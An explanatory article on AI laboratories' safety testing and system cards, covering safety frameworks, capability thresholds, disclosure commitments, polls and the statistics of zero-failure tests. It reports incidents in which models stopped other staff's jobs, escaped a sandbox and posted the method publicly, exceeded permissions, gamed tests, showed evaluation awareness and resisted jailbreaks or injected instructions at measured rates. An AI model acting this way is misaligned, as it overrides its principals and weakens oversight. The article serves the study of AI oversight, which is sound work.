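# Transparency of AI laboratories about safety testing

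## Safety tests, system cards and the first promises to publish

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new one for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Most publish an account of the tests, called a system card or sometimes a model card, when the model comes out. The company writes the card and runs most of the tests itself. California and the European Union now require some of this by law, but the practice began earlier. It grew out of an academic proposal about software such as face recognition, and then out of promises that companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024.

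### What companies test for

Safety evaluations measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the protections around it hold.

The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is an example of a test for dangerous ability. The model has to find the fault in laboratory protocols that have gone wrong. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that such a score means little unless it is compared with human experts' scores. A score below theirs is a natural reason to rule the risk out. Anthropic runs some tests of this kind on a "helpful-only" version of its model, one without safeguards, because a refusal would not show what the model knows.

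Companies also test what a model tends to do, since a model that can lie well may rarely do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, at least when it judged the harm to be low. Such a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, which is becoming harder to assume. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

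Safeguards need their own tests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has extra filters that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Testers try to get blocked answers with a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that the filters don't catch it. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how hard and how long the testers tried.

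### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic described its development and testing in unusual detail. During training, staff saved successive snapshots of the model and tested them. Early signs of its abilities worried the company enough that, for the first time, it kept a new model out of its staff's coding tools until a team had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might act against Anthropic from inside its own systems. The team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real coding requests from colleagues, and in another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders reviewed its recommendation, and wide internal use began on 24 February 2026, with the results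 still known only inside the company.

Internal deployment then produced the most worrying evidence. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When one researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's. In a test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The 24-hour check had missed the worst of this behaviour, and the company acknowledged that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first began using them. It explained that automated tests imitate long working sessions badly, that the worst behaviours are rare, and that a one-day window drew attention to the most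 blatant failures. Only Anthropic and some outside pilot users, who also had early versions, could have seen any of this happen.

Before release, Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattack, weapons development and loss of control. Each group knew its own findings, but Anthropic had all of them and included them in its own risk assessment. A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination on that assessment.

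On 7 April, six weeks after wide internal use began, Anthropic released the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and published the system card. A model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, reached general release in June. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model instead of answering them.

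### Frameworks and thresholds

A system card is about a particular model. A safety framework is a standing policy: it sets out which risks the company tests for, what results would trigger action, and what the action would be. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. (Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together.)

Frameworks work by setting capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which the AI evaluation organisation METR compares twelve frameworks, defines a threshold as a level at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon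 with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help better-resourced teams to make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Under the "if-then" logic of these policies, a company must have safeguards of matching strength in place if a test result reaches the threshold, and it stops if it cannot provide them. In practice, deciding whether a model has reached the threshold takes a good deal of judgment. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they were no longer very informative, so the company relied on trends in performance and on its own staff's impressions, which it called "inherently subjective". Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident either way about CB-1, and it applied strong safeguards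 regardless.

The "then" part of an if-then commitment can be vague too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. They concede that the standard is severe for such a young field, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores. A recurring weakness was wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in commitments about big decisions like pausing development. Such wording can leave an outsider unable to tell whether the company kept its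 word, even after comparing the framework with the system card.

### The promises, 2019 to 2024

The original model card was meant to be only one or two pages long. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, that developers attach one to each machine-learning model they release. They were worried about bias, because commercial face recognition had turned out to fail disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and this had been discovered only once the systems were in use. A card would therefore state what the model was for and break down its results by race, sex, age and combinations of these. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. They wanted the cards to be readable by policymakers and by people a model had harmed, who might use them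 to seek a remedy. Companies kept wide discretion, since the proposal was voluntary and assured them that they need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it credited model cards as an inspiration for its *GPT-4 System Card*, which also covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Starting in August 2022, the company had recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. It had also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the answer was "probably not yet". OpenAI acknowledged that the card was not comprehensive and that it had cherry-picked the examples. It also became much less open about how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training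 compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to show further technical details to third parties, but it did not name the auditors or give a date.

Four months later, seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments to the White House, set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more followed in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to publish a report with every significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

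The promise had large exceptions. Companies had to include tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decided that for itself. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than anything already on the market, so a company that only matched its best rival did not have to publish a report. It also covered only public releases, not internal deployment. Mythos Preview, which went to a handful of partners, would arguably have fallen outside it.

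The Alignment Forum post *Attaching requirements to model releases* argues that tying requirements to internal deployment has the same weakness as tying them to release, because a model can pose risks before the requirements apply. The post also predicts that companies will press safety staff to rush any work required before a model can launch.

The UK government took up the frameworks ahead of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asking leading companies to publish their safety policies and issuing *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* as a supporting guide. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies were to set thresholds for intolerable risk,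 explain how they had chosen them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below the threshold. They were also to assess risk across a model's whole life, including "as appropriate, before and during training", which covered earlier stages than the White House text did.

The Seoul signatories mainly promised to publish their safety policies and how they were carrying them out. They also reaffirmed, in general terms, the 2023 practice of reporting on individual models. Each company set its own thresholds and could withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would divulge commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company made that judgment itself. Ten of the sixteen signatories are among the twelve companies in METR's comparison. Companies also reported on their own compliance, as OpenAI did in *An Update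 on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which it prepared for the summit in France.

### Who receives a result, and who can check it

The Seoul text also provides that companies that cannot publish something should still share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from this provision. The question in its title is useful for any test result, because the possible recipients differ so much.

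A published system card is available to everyone, including people who hope to misuse the model, so a company has a real reason to leave out details such as the working steps of an attack. Publication also brings in experts whom the company would never have thought to ask. Reed and colleagues think this is valuable in a young science where testers sometimes work under severe time pressure before a release. A regulator can receive information that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish, and may have the power to act on it, though the public need not hear of it. An evaluator working under contract gets access to the model itself. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had outside evaluators test different versions, with and without harmlessness training. Readers of a system card have no comparable access, though Anthropic itself engaged the evaluators.

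Other companies also have reason to want test results, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well defeat another's. They can learn little about such tricks from public records. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), existing databases of AI incidents cover tangible harm from deployed systems, not vulnerabilities or near-misses. The White House signatories promised to set up or join a forum for exchanging such information, but they are also competitors, and a detailed test report is useful to a rival.

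People who read a published test score cannot always check it. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had used a format with one right answer per question, as its report noted. SecureBio later ran both models in a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. SecureBio recommends this format, but its recommendation came out after OpenAI's report. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% in the harder format and o1 scored 35%. Someone who had read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better than the old one at this work. SecureBio could discover the difference because it had its own test and could run the models.

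Outsiders cannot check much of what a system card contains because they don't have the lab's records. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is candid and often unflattering to the company, but readers still have to take its word that the incidents numbered a few dozen, and that clear cover-ups turned up in fewer than one in a million of its staff's coding sessions with the model.

Companies' early promises of outside checks were vaguer than their promises to publish. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to do so, according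 to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the findings of the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher objects that companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, with no independent body to settle a dispute before a model is released. Gallagher does not think auditors alone would fix this. If a company writes itself undemanding rules, an auditor will probably find that it complied with them.

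## Why outsiders ask to see the results

### The company judges its own model

Much of the case for disclosure rests on a conflict of interest. A company earns most from a model after releasing it, and it also decides whether the model is safe enough to release. This matters even if everyone involved is honest, because test results often need interpreting, and people whose employer has spent a great deal on a model may find the reassuring interpretation easier to believe.

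Some of the best evidence for this pressure comes from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the drafting of the third version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. On the day Anthropic released the new version, he published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of how the old one had affected the company's judgment.

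Anthropic staff generally took the old policy to mean that a model above certain high thresholds, for weapons or for automating AI research, would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something about as damaging. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely harmful to the company, with little public benefit in Karnofsky's view. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but added, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

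The admission deserves some weight because it doesn't flatter Anthropic, although it also helped Karnofsky's case for changing the policy. The second statement may well be true too, but a reader can't tell without seeing the evidence behind the calls.

The evidence can also stay inconclusive for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the space between these two positions a "grey zone" and expects companies to be in it for a long time. Reasonable people can disagree in this zone, so a company's interest in the answer probably influences its decision most there.

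Karnofsky proposes removing the penalty because he thinks a company will find it easier to report a risk honestly if it has not promised to punish itself for finding one. Anthropic used a similar argument to justify the new policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But the penalty was only one source of pressure. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing providers who pay for huge training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. If Hermle and Leicht are right, a company would still prefer reassuring results after it had dropped every threshold.

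The company with the conflict of interest also writes the disclosure, so publication might just give it an audience to impress. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research worries that asking for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, puts staff in the position of arguing for safety, under pressure to make their employer look good. Companies can also hide unwelcome evidence or not look for it.

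Redwood would rather have a risk report, which collects the evidence on both sides. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' own views of the danger, and questions on which there is too little evidence to rule a risk out. Outside reviewers would comment on it in public. The main counterargument Redwood gives is political. If the company has to prove its model is safe, weak evidence sounds like a reason to stop, whereas a risk report based on the same evidence may conclude that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous, which sounds like permission to carry on. Redwood agrees that the burden of proof should lie with developers, but it expects that demands for safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and it doubts that a bad one would move anyone to strong action.

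A commenter on the post doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors more candid about extreme dangers. The name alone seems unlikely to do so. The outside reviewers would probably make more difference, because they could ask for more information and say publicly if they didn't receive enough.

Publishing a report can also change how a company behaves, even if few outsiders read it. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought the safeguards met its standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it showed the company its biggest weaknesses. Afterwards, when someone proposed exempting a customer from a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

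### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

By September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits, there was a lot of talk of slowing AI development and having outside groups verify that companies kept their promises. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thought this was premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control, the danger that AI systems will undermine or escape human control, are too vague to verify or disprove.

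There are no settled methods for measuring how dangerous a model is. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either, so an auditor could presumably confirm every one of a company's statements and still not know how dangerous its model was.

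Cotra therefore wants much more evidence first, and of better quality. Companies should generate and publish a good deal of it themselves. Outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risk and find inventive ways to test them, as scientists do. Cotra eventually wants shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but nobody can argue sensibly about standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.

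Cotra uses "evidence transparency" to mean publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own judgments on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators'. Cotra expects three benefits from this.

Publishing safety test results would help companies learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally awkward to exchange details in private, and attempts to do so have proved very difficult, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Cotra often talks to researchers who read rival companies' system cards to see how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring a model. The cards usually lack the detail that would make them more useful to these researchers.

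Cotra's hope depends on companies being willing to describe their problems, and candour may harm them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, was unusually open about the model's bad behaviour in tests, and Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might disclose less to avoid a similar backlash. The magazine's examples don't really support this, because both happened before Anthropic's card came out. Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without one. Still, companies have an incentive to disclose less, because someone who compares a frank card with a thin one may conclude that the frank company has the more dangerous model.

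A law that applied to every company would help, since no company would have to go first. Karnofsky hopes that comparison will put pressure on companies even without such a law, because if some publish good risk reports, observers will notice when others publish poor ones. Karnofsky says the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI in general. It also depends on whether readers notice what a company has left out, which is harder than noticing bad news.

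If staff expect that anything they share internally may appear in a public report, they may share less, and the company may investigate less. Redwood describes this worry as the company "burying its head in the sand". Neither a law nor comparison deals with it. A rule that companies must publish their results does not cover tests they chose not to run.

The second benefit Cotra expects is that scientists outside the companies could join the discussion of standards. They now know far too little to contribute much. They would bring different experience and, more importantly, different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Cotra thinks standards written with their help would strike a very different balance between safety and speed.

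OpenAI's own testing failed to detect that an update to its model GPT-4o had made it sycophantic. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that external experts might have spotted the mistake. But they could have done so only if OpenAI had let them try the update before release, since a system card published on release day would have come too late.

Giving outsiders this much detail takes the time of scarce employees, often the ones who run the safety tests. Karnofsky warns that burdensome requirements with modest benefits divert safety staff from more important work. They can also lead people to satisfy the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety work in general. Redwood concedes that its own proposal would be "somewhat expensive and complex" and suggests that companies begin with pilots. But a careful company should do some of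 this work anyway, as Anthropic's experience with its safeguards report suggests.

The last benefit Cotra describes is that if evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which ones are competent and which are too lenient. If an outside group publishes only its verdict on a company, readers cannot judge whether it did a good job, and the company could hire a friendly group and advertise the result.

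Cotra works for METR and so has an interest in demand for outside investigations, though the proposal would also expose METR's work to more criticism. The essay acknowledges that evaluators have limited time and that companies will insist on removing some commercially sensitive material. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra nonetheless believes that a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine". That may be a little generous, because the investigators chose what to include and saw what they left out.

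### Customers, legislators and people who never chose the risk

Hospitals, banks and other organizations that build on a model also want the results, because they need to know whether the safeguards they rely on exist and work. Investors and insurers have similar questions. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, which makes it hard for a market in such insurance to develop. For most of these purposes, however, confidential access would be enough. A large customer can ask for test results under a non-disclosure agreement, but a small one probably can't, so it has more to gain from publication.

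Legislators hear that they should not regulate AI until there is strong evidence of harm, yet companies hold much of that evidence. Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. Demands for more evidence also served as a delaying tactic in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Hadfield-Menell concludes that the first rules should help people identify and study the risks.

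This argument could justify a lot of paperwork, which would burden small companies most. *AI Model Facts*, published by the start-up investor Andreessen Horowitz, takes their side. But it accepts that without disclosure laws, the public might over time understand comparatively less about closed AI systems, and that closing this gap could help people choose between products.

The moral claim is strongest for people who have not chosen the risk. Someone who has never used a chatbot could still suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that a model helped to cause. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders bear the consequences of these systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them. Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, and that the company seems to have known this for many months before the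 public learned of it.

Some outsiders may later want compensation. Transparency lets people hold companies accountable when their systems cause harm, as the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) told a California working group.

Some findings are better suited to a private warning. If a company discovers that its model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know quickly so they can prepare defences. But a private warning would not let the people at risk object to the release or find out whether the officials had acted.

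### What the polls show

Most Americans say they want AI companies to publish the results of safety tests. Verasight, a polling firm, surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. It asked whether they supported or opposed a rule that would make AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest models. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 55% strongly supported the rule, another 34% supported it, and 11% opposed it. Strong support was more common among people aged 65 and over (63%) than among those under 30 (47%).

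The question did not mention any drawbacks, and the published answers include no "not sure", so 89% is probably the high end of what a pollster would find. Support also depends on wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. None of the eight asked about publishing test results, but they suggest that a majority supports some kind of oversight even when the wording changes.

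*AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, describes a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September. Most respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, which may help explain why people want to see the results for themselves. But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the poll did not show whether respondents would put that or safety first.

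People can favour disclosure without caring much about it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a new advocacy organisation, in which AI came last of the 13 issues that voters said they cared about. A legislator who reads these polls could reasonably expect voters to approve of a disclosure law, but also to forgive legislators for not passing one.

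### Whether readers can judge what they are shown

In the Verasight survey, 56% of respondents said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion on whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Most people will never read a system card, and many who do will not be able to tell whether a low score on a virology test is good news. A long, technical and confidently worded document may reassure them more than it should.

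Experts can read the results on other people's behalf, as they do with medical trials. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the experts have incomplete information too. Published information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether its conclusions hold in other settings, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential. The paper concludes that transparency alone cannot create well-calibrated trust, meaning trust roughly as strong as the facts justify, and recommends independent auditors with secure access to the companies' private information.

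Brundage's own institute, AVERI, exists to promote this kind of auditing, so the conclusion is unsurprising. But most of the other authors work elsewhere, and the argument that even an expert can't interpret a result the company has left out doesn't depend on who makes it.

Publication is still needed when auditors check the results, because readers have to decide whether to trust the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors publish at least a summary or redacted report, and would set up a separate body to oversee the auditors. Cotra would go further and have evaluators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

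They also differ on where to start. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and measure their practices against existing standards, while Cotra doubts that the claims and standards are good enough yet. Both may be right about different questions. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check today whether it has installed the filters it describes. It is much harder to check whether the company's next model would try to escape human control, and companies have not yet made a precise enough claim about that for an auditor to verify.

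## How a test result becomes a claim in a system card

A system card opens with short claims, for example that a model poses a low risk of some disaster. To reach such a claim, testers choose a risk and a test for it, and decide which version of the model to use and whether to leave its safeguards on. They try to get the model's best performance, score the result and compare the score with a threshold. The company then writes its conclusion. A different choice at any point could have changed the claim, so readers need to know what the testers did.

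Two cards from September 2026 show what these documents contain. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 210 pages, including a four-page summary. Its chapters cover the dangers named in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, hacking, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), alignment, the model's possible welfare, and ordinary performance, such as coding and office work. About 16 pages cover chemical and biological weapons, and 40 cover ordinary performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. It begins with refusals and resistance to manipulation, and the assessment under the company's Preparedness Framework starts on page 71.

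### Choosing a risk and a test

The risk of biological weapons is too broad to test without a threat model, which is an account of who might do the harm, what stops them now and how the AI model could help. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, involve different people with different obstacles, so they need different tests.

For Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model released in June 2026, Anthropic used three tests related to known weapons. The model had to complete tasks involved in acquiring and synthesising a virus, answer virology questions that included images, and design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics developed two more tests, for novel weapons. In one, the model designed RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people who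 work on machine learning in biology.

Each test measures a skill that a weapon-maker might need but doesn't involve making a weapon, so readers have to judge how closely the skill matches the danger, which they often can't do. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons but described it only in general terms. Reed and colleagues point out that the questions might have asked the model to look up facts or to reason and plan, which would have very different implications.

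Readers also need to know which tests a company skipped. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Sonnet 5. It did not have experts probe the model, and it ran no trials to measure how much the model helped people. It explained that Sonnet 5 was less capable than models it had already assessed, which is a sensible reason to test less. But its conclusion that the model gives limited help with novel weapons depends heavily on those earlier assessments being right.

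The choice of test can also make a new model look better than its predecessors. OpenAI tested whether Astra would resist a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did worse, as OpenAI acknowledges, so some of Astra's lead comes from how the company collected the prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. This helps to show that Astra had not just learned particular tricks, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

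Comparing companies is harder still. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, and Astra was its first model to reach it. Anthropic reports on hacking in a separate chapter from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader who looked only for crossed thresholds could easily conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous at hacking, when the companies had simply organised their policies differently.

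### The version and its safeguards

The snapshots a company saves during training may behave differently from one another, and safeguards also change how a model behaves. Testers should remove the safeguards to learn what a model could do for a determined criminal, and leave them on to learn what an ordinary user will experience.

Anthropic notes in its system card for Mythos 5.1 which configuration it used for each test, with the final version of the model as the default. OpenAI tested Astra's responses to harmful requests without the separate filters that surround the model in its products, so the released product should do better than those scores suggest. But OpenAI left the protections for minors on when it tested how the model treats users under 18. Someone who compared the two sets of scores without noticing this might credit the model with good behaviour that came partly from those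 protections.

OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for its older models, for comparison, may come from later versions than the ones it first released, and that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

Outside evaluators often get an unfinished model. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. METR found this version substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It identifies the version it tested and directs readers to a later assessment, for which it had much more internal information. Without those details, a reader of the card might have assumed that METR had tested the released model.

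### Getting the model's best performance

A model may score low on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers used a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or left out a useful tool. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 system card for o3 that such tests "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities".

A company can use a high score on a coding test to help sell its model, but a high score on a weapons test may oblige it to add expensive safeguards. Readers would therefore like to know whether the company put as much effort into the weapons test as into the coding test.

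For Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran its automated weapons tests on several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, and published the highest score on each test. This is a cautious choice, since the released version may be less capable than the best version tested. But if every version was tested with the same bad prompt, even the highest score would understate what the model can do.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes Anthropic's account of a larger exercise with Mythos 5.2 that had a related problem. Teams used the model on two scientific problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. They reported significant operational difficulties, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools, and not necessarily to the model. A group with better software might have got more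 out of the same model.

### Scoring

When human experts grade the answers, readers need to know who the experts were and how often they agreed. When another AI model grades them, readers need to know which model it was and whether anybody compared its grades with a human's. Readers also need the number of questions and runs, and some measure of uncertainty. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its test of fixed jailbreaks, which helps readers tell a real improvement from luck.

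Models sometimes find a way to score well without doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect such cheating in its own tests. AISI treats the rates it found as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cases. In one hacking test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

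Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, after an improved check found solutions that the test's designers had not intended. One score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% and another from 86.81% to 86.57%. The changes are small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but they show that a score reported to two decimal places can depend on a check that missed some unintended solutions.

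### What zero failures can show

If testers put a model in 300 situations where it might delete a colleague's files without permission, and it never does, they still can't conclude that it never would.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 runs with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on *p* is therefore about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

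A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 deletions in a million uses. The real number might be much smaller, or zero, but the testers can't tell from 300 clean runs. They would need about three million clean runs to bring the upper limit down to one failure in a million uses.

The problem gets worse when a company runs many tests. If a model has a true failure rate of 1% on each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and testers try each kind 300 times, then on average about one kind will show no failures by luck. A company that put that result in its summary would be telling the truth but misleading readers.

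*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports results from a test that OpenAI based on an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so in "0% of cases".

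The improvement is almost certainly real. If Astra had failed as often as Sol, it would have had only about one chance in 700 of completing even ten independent runs without a failure. The upper limit on Astra's true failure rate depends on the number of runs. It would be about 10% after 30 runs without a failure, and 0.1% after 3,000.

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but often they are not. If the 300 runs consisted of ten situations repeated 30 times each, and the model always did the same thing in a given situation, the testers would have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

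Even a correct calculation applies only to situations like those in the test. Real users upload strange documents, work with a model for hours and connect it to tools that the testers never considered. If a model fails only under conditions that the test leaves out, three million clean runs would not reveal the failure. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, for example, missed the worst behaviour that later appeared in internal use. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

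A test can also be harder than real use. OpenAI built some of its tests of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Multiplying such a rate by the number of real requests would overestimate the number of harmful responses.

Attackers are a special case because they look for the conditions under which a model fails, and they can keep trying. OpenAI tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages. Astra resisted them 99.79% of the time, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 330 attempts. OpenAI accounts for persistence in a different test of jailbreaks over several messages, which the model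 passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

### From a score to a conclusion

A threshold is usually a capability described in words, such as being able to replace a rare expert, while a test produces a number. Someone has to decide whether that number means the model has the capability. Ideally, the company would say before testing what result would change its conclusion.

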